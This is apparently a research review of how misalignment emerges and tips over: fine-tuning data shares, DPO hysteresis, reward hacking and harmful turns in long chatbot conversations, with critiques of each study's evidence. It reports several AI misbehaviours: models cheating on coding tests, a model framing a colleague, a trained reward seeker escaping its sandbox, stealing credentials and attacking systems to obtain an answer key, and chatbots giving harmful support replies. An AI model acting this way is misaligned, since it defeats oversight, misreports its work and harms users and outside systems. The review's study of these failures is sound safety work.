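*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plotted misalignment against training loss instead of training steps. In most cases, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. If the loss halves several times within a few steps, this smooth logarithmic relationship will look like a jump on a chart of training steps.

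They also tested whether training could settle into two distinct stable states. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. If two such states existed, some runs might have ended up much better aligned than others with a similar or higher loss. They found no such runs, and the largest difference between runs shrank as they sampled more responses, as chance differences do. This is evidence against two stable states, though for only one model and dataset.

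| Study | Models | Harmful data | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Several families | Bad advice | Adapter direction and scaled misalignment | Change within a narrow window |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Mainly financial advice | Adapter direction and ordinary misalignment | One turn, no clear match with behavior |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open models | Insecure code and medical advice | Difference from a matched model (code) | Late for code, early for medical advice |
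| Zhang and colleagues | Two Qwen models and Phi-4 | Several kinds | Misalignment against training loss | Mostly smooth |

An adapter can learn a new direction within a few steps while the model's ordinary behavior changes smoothly with the loss, so these studies do not flatly contradict one another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a reason why training would favor that direction. General misalignment reaches a lower loss than misalignment confined to the training topic, and it is more robust to perturbations. This explains why training moves the model toward general misalignment, but the change could still be gradual.

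### The share of harmful examples

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of flawed examples in a fine-tuning set of 6,000. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice in the set was subtly wrong, but with code, even mild misalignment required 75% of the examples to be insecure, so no single critical share applies to both kinds of data. The shares they tested were also too far apart to show how abruptly the behavior changed between them.

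Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, report a threshold at 50% correct data, but they tested only five mixtures. They also describe their results inconsistently, saying in one place that 10% to 25% incorrect data has an insignificant effect on alignment and in another that the same amount increases dangerous and misaligned outputs tenfold.

The apparent threshold also depends on the test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. With 20% poisonous recipes, a model seemed aligned in the standard evaluation but acted misaligned when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Misalignment rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes. A sweep that used only the standard questions would overestimate the share at which the switch occurs.

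Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can be reversed quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% after about 120 examples. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%. On a broader test, some misaligned behaviors had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The quick recovery suggests that the misaligned state was not very stable, but the experiment did not test for hysteresis.

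### Hysteresis in preference training

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested for hysteresis in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each pair, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−βm))

where m is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The control parameter is β. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger alignment pressure. In the usual derivation of DPO, however, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it is risky to read the results as effects of too much alignment.

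Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. The order parameters were differences in log-probability between right and wrong answers to a few fixed questions. In Mistral-7B, the average difference for three logic questions was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which Pollanen describes as a narrow pocket with sharp edges. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score did not change this way, and Qwen-1.5-7B's scores changed smoothly.

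The pocket may be mostly noise. Its logic scores were 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15, with −0.06 at β = 0.009. The main sweep used one seed, and across five seeds at β = 0.006 the score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, as large as most of these differences. The sweep's scores could equally well come from a smooth hump that peaks near zero.

The hysteresis test used two paths to the same final setting in Mistral-7B, with five seeds per path. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the path had no effect.

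| Questions | β = 0.01 for 200 steps | β = 0.02 for 200 steps, then 0.01 for 200 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.11 |

The second path gave worse results, but it was also twice as long, so the extra training alone could have caused the decline. The experiment lacks a control run with β = 0.01 for all 400 steps. Even if that run did well, path dependence would not establish a fold, because 200 steps may be too few for training to settle. A stronger test would be to continue training at β = 0.01 and check whether the two groups of models eventually converge.

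Pollanen reports this test only for Mistral-7B, so it is unknown whether the other two models are also path-dependent. The questions mostly measure ability. The category closest to alignment, resisting false claims, had only two questions, so its result could be due to chance.

### When models learn to cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training by cheating. For example, a model may make a program exit before the tests can fail. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that models that learned such tricks on coding tasks then behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. If misalignment begins when cheating does, developers could use a rise in cheating as a warning sign.

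In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models. In one setting, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first learned about the tricks from about 70,000 synthetic documents. All four models learned to cheat in most runs with prompts, and two of them did so in the setting with documents.

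Misalignment was much less consistent. In the most misaligned runs with prompts, the misalignment rate averaged 4% to 6.4% across evaluations. With the documents, the average reached 12.8% in one 7-billion-parameter model, mostly because that model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test. An alarm based on cheating would therefore have gone off in many runs with little misalignment.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether misalignment came before, with or after cheating, because Golechha and colleagues evaluated every checkpoint in only one run. For the others, they picked a checkpoint just after cheating peaked. In two of the four models, reading the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so the onset of cheating was not the only cause of misalignment.

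Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious case from Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model of the same class as the company's Opus models on 80 environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the final model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The original model never made such attacks.

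This is strong evidence that the training caused the change. But comparing only the first and last models cannot show whether the change was abrupt or gradual. The final model also seemed aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a misaligned way to earn a high reward, so ordinary alignment tests could have missed the change no matter how closely spaced the checkpoints were.

### Forecasts of misalignment

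Wang and colleagues come closest to forecasting misalignment from a model's internal state. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits that state into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. A "toxic persona" feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in their main set.

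The feature became substantially more active when 5% of the training data was harmful, although the misalignment score was still 0%. A developer could take this as a warning that more data of the same kind would be dangerous, but would not know how much more, since the behavior changed at 25% harmful data for health advice and 75% for code. If the developer added no more harmful data, the same signal might be a false alarm. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, and they did not test an alarm threshold on new runs.

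A misalignment direction found in a model trained on one dataset may not transfer to a model trained on another. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This made the medical model more misaligned, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment.

Li and colleagues can, however, predict which prompts will be affected. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far a prompt's internal state lay from the average state of the training prompts. The closer it was, the more malicious the response tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Each data point averaged up to 20 prompts, and they chose the layer that worked best, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Testers could still use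 the method to choose which prompts to check first, but it does not predict when in training the change will happen.

Several groups have replicated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and in open models. The one attempted replication covered here did not reproduce the link between a sudden internal turn and a sudden change in behavior, and the evidence for hysteresis comes from a single model with an uncontrolled difference in training length. None of these studies forecast the step at which a new run would become misaligned. Howe's approach to induction would suit this problem. It would involve setting a fixed alarm on the persona feature or the adapter's direction, then testing it on new runs, half of them trained on harmless data of the same length and format.

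## Sudden turns in long conversations

A long conversation has the lasting state that separate prompts lack, and it can become harmful after many harmless exchanges.

### A formula for the turn

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived a formula for when a response changes from good to bad content. They began with a single attention head. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, applied the formula to whole language models, using three vectors:

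- C, the conversation state, is the average of the model's internal states over all tokens so far.
- B, the center of desirable output, is the average internal state for six sample phrases, such as "The Earth is round".
- D, the center of undesirable output, is the same average for six phrases such as "The Earth is flat".

The dot product of two vectors, written B·D, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. In the simplified head, each earlier piece of text gets a weight equal to the exponential of its dot product with the latest piece. The head averages all the pieces using these weights, and the next piece is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with that average.

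Suppose the text so far is C followed by n good pieces. The latest piece is B, so C has the weight exp(B·C) and each good piece has the weight exp(B·B). Bad output overtakes good output when

exp(B·C) × C·(D − B) + n × exp(B·B) × B·(D − B) > 0

Setting the left side to zero and solving for n gives

n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] exp(B·(C − B))

There are three cases:

- If C·(D − B) is positive, the output is bad from the start and n* is 0.
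- If C·(D − B) is negative and B·D is larger than B·B, the output starts well and turns bad after n* pieces, rounded up.
- If C·(D − B) is negative and B·D is smaller than B·B, the output stays good and n* is infinite.

For example, let B = (1, 0), D = (1.2, 1) and C = (0.8, −0.76). Then C·(D − B) is −0.6 and B·(B − D) is −0.2, so the fraction is 3. The exponential is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, so n* is about 2.5 and the head should produce three good pieces and then a bad one. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the head sampled between B and D at temperature 1 instead of always choosing the one with the higher score.

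| Good pieces so far | Score of D minus score of B | Chance that the next piece is bad, if sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 35% |
| 1 | −0.16 | 46% |
| 2 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 53% |

The scores of the two outputs change gradually, and the turn is abrupt only because the head always picks the output with the higher score. Johnson and Huo (2025) likewise note in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* that a higher temperature broadens the transition. The formula therefore locates a tie between two outputs, not a fold bifurcation.

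The turn never comes if B·D is below B·B, because each good piece then increases good output's lead. For instance, if D = (0.9, 1), B·D is 0.9 and B·B is 1, so as good pieces accumulate, the average approaches B, where good output still leads by 0.1. The formula gives −6.9 here, so one has to check the signs before using it. Bad text also favors more bad text in this example, since D·D is 1.81, compared with 0.9 for B·D. This is the closest the theory comes to having two self-sustaining states, and it predicts no turn in this case.

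A delayed turn requires the vector D to be longer than B, because otherwise B·D could not exceed B·B. The prediction therefore depends on both the lengths and the directions of the internal states.

Earlier text also changes the forecast. In the first example, asking the same question twice delays the turn from after three good pieces to after five, and placing one piece of bad text before the question brings it forward to after one. By the same reasoning, Johnson and Huo argue that being polite to a chatbot makes almost no difference, because words like "please" should be nearly perpendicular to both B and D, which they assumed and did not measure.

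Johnson and Huo (2026) later presented the single-head version of the theory in PNAS Nexus, in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Patterns published a study by the same pair in October 2026. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to many interacting tokens and treats the turn as the first time the state crosses from one output's region into the other's.

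### Tests on language models

The main test used seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. Johnson and Huo predicted whether the turn would be immediate or delayed for each of the 21 combinations. They were right in 19 cases, and guessing by coin flip would do that well about once in 9,000 tries.

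Coin-flipping is too weak a baseline because most of the turns were immediate. For an earlier version of the test, which covered the six smaller models, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports that the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases and that always answering "immediate" was right in 13. A method with a 13-in-18 chance of being right on each case would get at least 16 correct about 9% of the time. Only five of the 18 turns were delayed, and a warning could help only with those.

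For immediate turns, the prediction and the measurement also appear to use the same criterion, so they would agree automatically. The formula predicts an immediate turn if, after one generated token, the internal state's dot product with D is at least as large as its dot product with B. The observed turn is the first step at which the same comparison favors D.

A more independent check used labels for whole sentences produced by the six smaller models. The labels agreed with the internal measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", and the two have similar internal states. But the label for bad sentences also covered off-topic and degenerate text, which models this small often produce regardless of the question. The check therefore provides little evidence about harmful content specifically.

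The hand-picked phrases add further uncertainty. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases for each center, the confidence interval for C·(D − B) included zero for many combinations of model and question, so in those cases the data do not settle whether the formula should predict good or bad output first. Johnson and Huo rely instead on all six models giving the same sign for the questions about the Earth and vaccines. This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results, because the models learned from similar web text and were tested with the same phrases.

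Other tests support parts of the theory. In Pythia-12B, the largest of the seven models, C·(D − B) for the flat-Earth question was slightly negative in the first few layers and then grew to 405 times its early size. For a control question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. Some growth is expected because internal states get longer from layer to layer, which enlarges every dot product. The difference between the two questions is more informative, but only one control question was tested.

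Johnson and Huo also ran 50 simulations of one full transformer block, with random variations in its weights. Every simulation turned bad within 12 steps, and 40 did so at step 5, compared with step 4 for the attention head alone. Normalization and the other parts of a block therefore need not remove the effect. But the simulations started from vectors already known to produce a turn, and the attention weights followed a simple design with small random changes, so the results do not show how often a trained model has such vectors.

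Johnson and Huo's only evidence that the formula applies to commercial chatbots is a resemblance between its terms and features of a report on ChatGPT, such as worsening severity over a conversation. The report, by a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts. Many other explanations would predict the same features, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure B, C and D in ChatGPT. The seven models in the main test had no safety training, so the formula remains untested on a model trained to refuse.

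### Harmful content in real chatbot conversations

The largest dataset contains 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo used existing annotations to study when a reply was likely to be harmful. They report odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of a harmful reply change when a predictor rises by one unit.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
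|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was harmful | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| Harmful message from the user just before | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Harmful content clearly tends to follow harmful content, and length alone has no detectable effect. The size of the first odds ratio, 4.73, depends on the unit used for the harmful share, though. If the share runs from 0 to 1, the ratio compares an entirely harmful history with an entirely harmless one, and a rise from 10% to 20% would multiply the odds by only about 1.17.

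A very simple account predicts this order of effects, although Johnson and Huo argue that no competing account does. If each conversation has its own fixed rate of harmful content, with no dynamics, the share of harmful content over many earlier turns estimates that rate better than the latest message does, so it is the stronger predictor.

Harmful replies also clustered more than they did when the researchers shuffled the labels within each conversation, which a fixed rate cannot explain. The clusters could come from a change of topic partway through, or from harmful text that stays in the context and prompts more of the same, as the Chinese text did in Liu's release test. The result is compatible with the formula but does not test it, because the annotations served as both predictors and outcomes and nobody computed B, C or D for these conversations.

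The later paper also describes its result as a prediction made 11 months before the dataset appeared. The formula was public by then, and it implies that earlier bad text makes a turn come sooner. But the 2025 paper discusses a single response from one attention head, and its main text does not set out the three conversational predictions that the later paper tests.

### Slow drift and sudden failure

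Records of long conversations with larger models seem to conflict on whether failures build up slowly. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 as mental health supporters. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients, each of whom talked to all three models for up to 20 turns. It also judged every reply for breaches, such as promising that the patient would definitely be fine, acting as a therapist or endorsing self-harm.

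In one version of the test, the patient followed a script that became more demanding. In the other, the patient adapted each message to the model's last reply. The final column below gives the average turn at which a breach would occur if every turn had the same chance of a breach and the overall share of breaches were unchanged.

| Patient's approach | Conversations with a breach | Average turn of first breach | Expected with a constant chance |
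|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 87.3% | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Adaptive | 88% | 4.6 | 7.2 |

Breaches under the script came later than they would have if the risk were constant, by more than sampling error can explain, so the risk rose during these conversations. But the script called for increasing pressure, so the rise may reflect harder messages rather than a gradual weakening of the model's limits. Giving the late messages to a model with no earlier conversation could separate the two explanations. Adaptive breaches came earlier than they would have under a constant risk, which suggests that some conversations led to a breach easily while others went a long time without one.

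The study cannot show a slow drift within a single conversation, because the judge gave a yes-or-no answer and the conversation ended at the first yes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of severity is still needed.

An exploratory analysis posted on an online forum reached the opposite conclusion. It followed 26 conversations with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 14, the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't", and the other 12 were jailbreak attempts. The model broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and the analysis classified 20 of these failures as sharp. The sharp failures occurred most often near turn 10.

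The analysis recorded internal states only at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so a change that took four turns could happen entirely between two recordings and look like a single step. The behavioral label has the same problem as the judge's label, because a single contraction counts as a failure.

A yes-or-no label can make a steadily rising risk look sudden in one conversation and gradual across many. Suppose the chance of a breach rises by one percentage point per turn, from 1% at turn 1 to 20% at turn 20. In any conversation with a breach, the label changes from "no breach" to "breach" in a single turn. Across many conversations, the share with a breach climbs smoothly, reaching 43% by turn 10 and 90% by turn 20.

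To tell a sudden change from a gradual one, researchers would need to sample many replies at every turn of the same conversation and grade their severity. If the probability of a severe reply rose from 5% to 90% between neighboring turns, that would be good evidence of a sharp change, although the rise could still be a smooth response to one unusually persuasive message.

### Critical slowing down in arguments between people

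The most direct search for critical slowing down in conversation concerns people. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, models how two people stop repairing misunderstandings. If q is the probability that each tries to repair the conversation, its next value is

q' = 1/(1 + exp(−β(αq − κ)))

where α is the benefit of mutual repair, β is how strongly people respond to that benefit, and κ is the burden of repair. The burden grows when the two attach different emotions to the same words. One person might say "fine" to mean that a dispute is settled, while the other hears surrender.

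This is the two-token loop in another form, with βα equal to 2K. Two stable states are possible when βα is above 4, the same condition as K above 2. With α = 2 and β = 3, repair collapses from about 79% to 4% when the burden passes 1.138 and recovers only when the burden falls below 0.862. The model therefore has a fold with hysteresis, and it predicts rising variance and autocorrelation before the collapse.

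Litchiowong looked for these signs in 652 discussions of at least ten turns between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. The test was whether variance rose or fell over the five turns before the attack, or before the end of a civil discussion. A trend of 1 means a steady rise and −1 a steady fall.

| Measure | Trend before an attack | Trend in civil discussions | Effect size |
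|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of differences in vocabulary | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Variance of differences in emotional meaning | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| Variance of attempts at repair | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Autocorrelation of differences in vocabulary | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.29 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but only the autocorrelation of vocabulary differences changed as the theory predicts. The theory predicts a rise in variance before attacks, but all three variance measures fell, and fell more than in civil discussions. Litchiowong suggests that variance peaks earlier and then falls as the conversation settles into its new state. That is possible, but the test was meant to measure the approach to the collapse, and an explanation that fits both a rise and a fall is hard to refute.

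The effects are also small. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen derailing discussion would rank above a randomly chosen civil one only about 60% of the time with an effect of 0.36, and about 56% with an effect of 0.20, compared with 50% by chance.

In a separate test, a classifier used the first 60% of each discussion to predict whether it would end in an attack. Its best AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the measure of emotional meaning did not help. That measure also uses each speaker's later messages, so nobody could calculate it during a live conversation. When Litchiowong moved the five-turn window back by one turn, the measure's result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

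In a second dataset of 1,169 Reddit debates, only one of four reported indicators was significant, with an effect size of 0.16. That indicator, which measured changes in hostility, had not been significant on Wikipedia. Litchiowong suggests that shorter threads and less reliable labels may explain the difference, but acknowledges that the Wikipedia signal may not generalize.

The forum analysis of Llama also looked for a rise in variance before failures and found none, but it had little chance of detecting one with at most six recordings per conversation.

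### False alarms and recovery

Forecasting models can also predict derailment without relying on critical slowing down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) studied a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. After every comment in a Reddit debate, the model estimates the probability of an eventual personal attack, and it raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. It caught 76.1% of the derailing debates, on average 3.9 comments before the attack, but also raised alarms in 34.3% of the debates that stayed civil.

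Many of these alarms came at moments of tension that soon passed. After the model raised an alarm, the estimated risk fell with the next comment 61% of the time, compared with 24% for human forecasters. Nine volunteers who read 84 debates one comment at a time had a false-alarm rate of 15.6% in their second round, while the model's rate on the same debates was 36.2%. However, the volunteers missed more attacks than the model did, catching 55.6% of them.

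Kim and colleagues therefore added a step before each alarm. A language model writes ten possible next comments, and the system waits if at least eight of them would bring the risk back below the threshold. This reduced the false-alarm rate to 26.7% without changing overall accuracy, but the system caught only 68.4% of the attacks. Waiting at random was less effective, as was adjusting the threshold, even when the researchers chose the threshold using the test data.

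Half of the test debates ended in an attack. If only 2% did, about 5% of the improved system's alarms would be correct. Warnings in ecology have the same base-rate problem.

Most of these tense moments also eased without any intervention, whereas a conversation that had passed a fold would not return when the pressure eased slightly. A high estimated risk is therefore poor evidence that a conversation has passed a point of no return. These recoveries do not rule out a fold further along, because the risk is only a model's estimate from the text.

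### Warnings before a model's own turn

None of these studies provides a usable warning that a language model is about to change its behavior abruptly. Johnson and Huo propose recalculating n* at every turn as an alarm, but they have not tested it on new conversations with a safety-trained model or measured its false-alarm rate. Cheng and colleagues recorded when breaches occurred without trying to forecast them. Litchiowong's signals and Kim and colleagues' alarms concern people rather than language models.

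The forum analysis tried to predict from internal states at turn 5 whether the model would eventually fail. It was right in 10 of the 14 conversations about contractions, or 71.4%. The model failed in nine of the 14, so always predicting failure would have been right 64% of the time. The forecast did better by only one conversation, and the analysis could choose its predictors from 80 layers.

The deferral method may transfer better than either the formula or the search for rising variance. Kim and colleagues had to imitate the people in a debate, whereas a developer can sample replies from the actual model. After each turn, the developer could generate ten plausible next messages from the user and ten replies to each, then count how many of the 100 replies are harmful. This test would look only one turn ahead, but it requires neither a fold nor hand-picked phrases. It would work only if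 the simulated messages resembled what the user wrote next, which is least likely with someone who adapts to every refusal.
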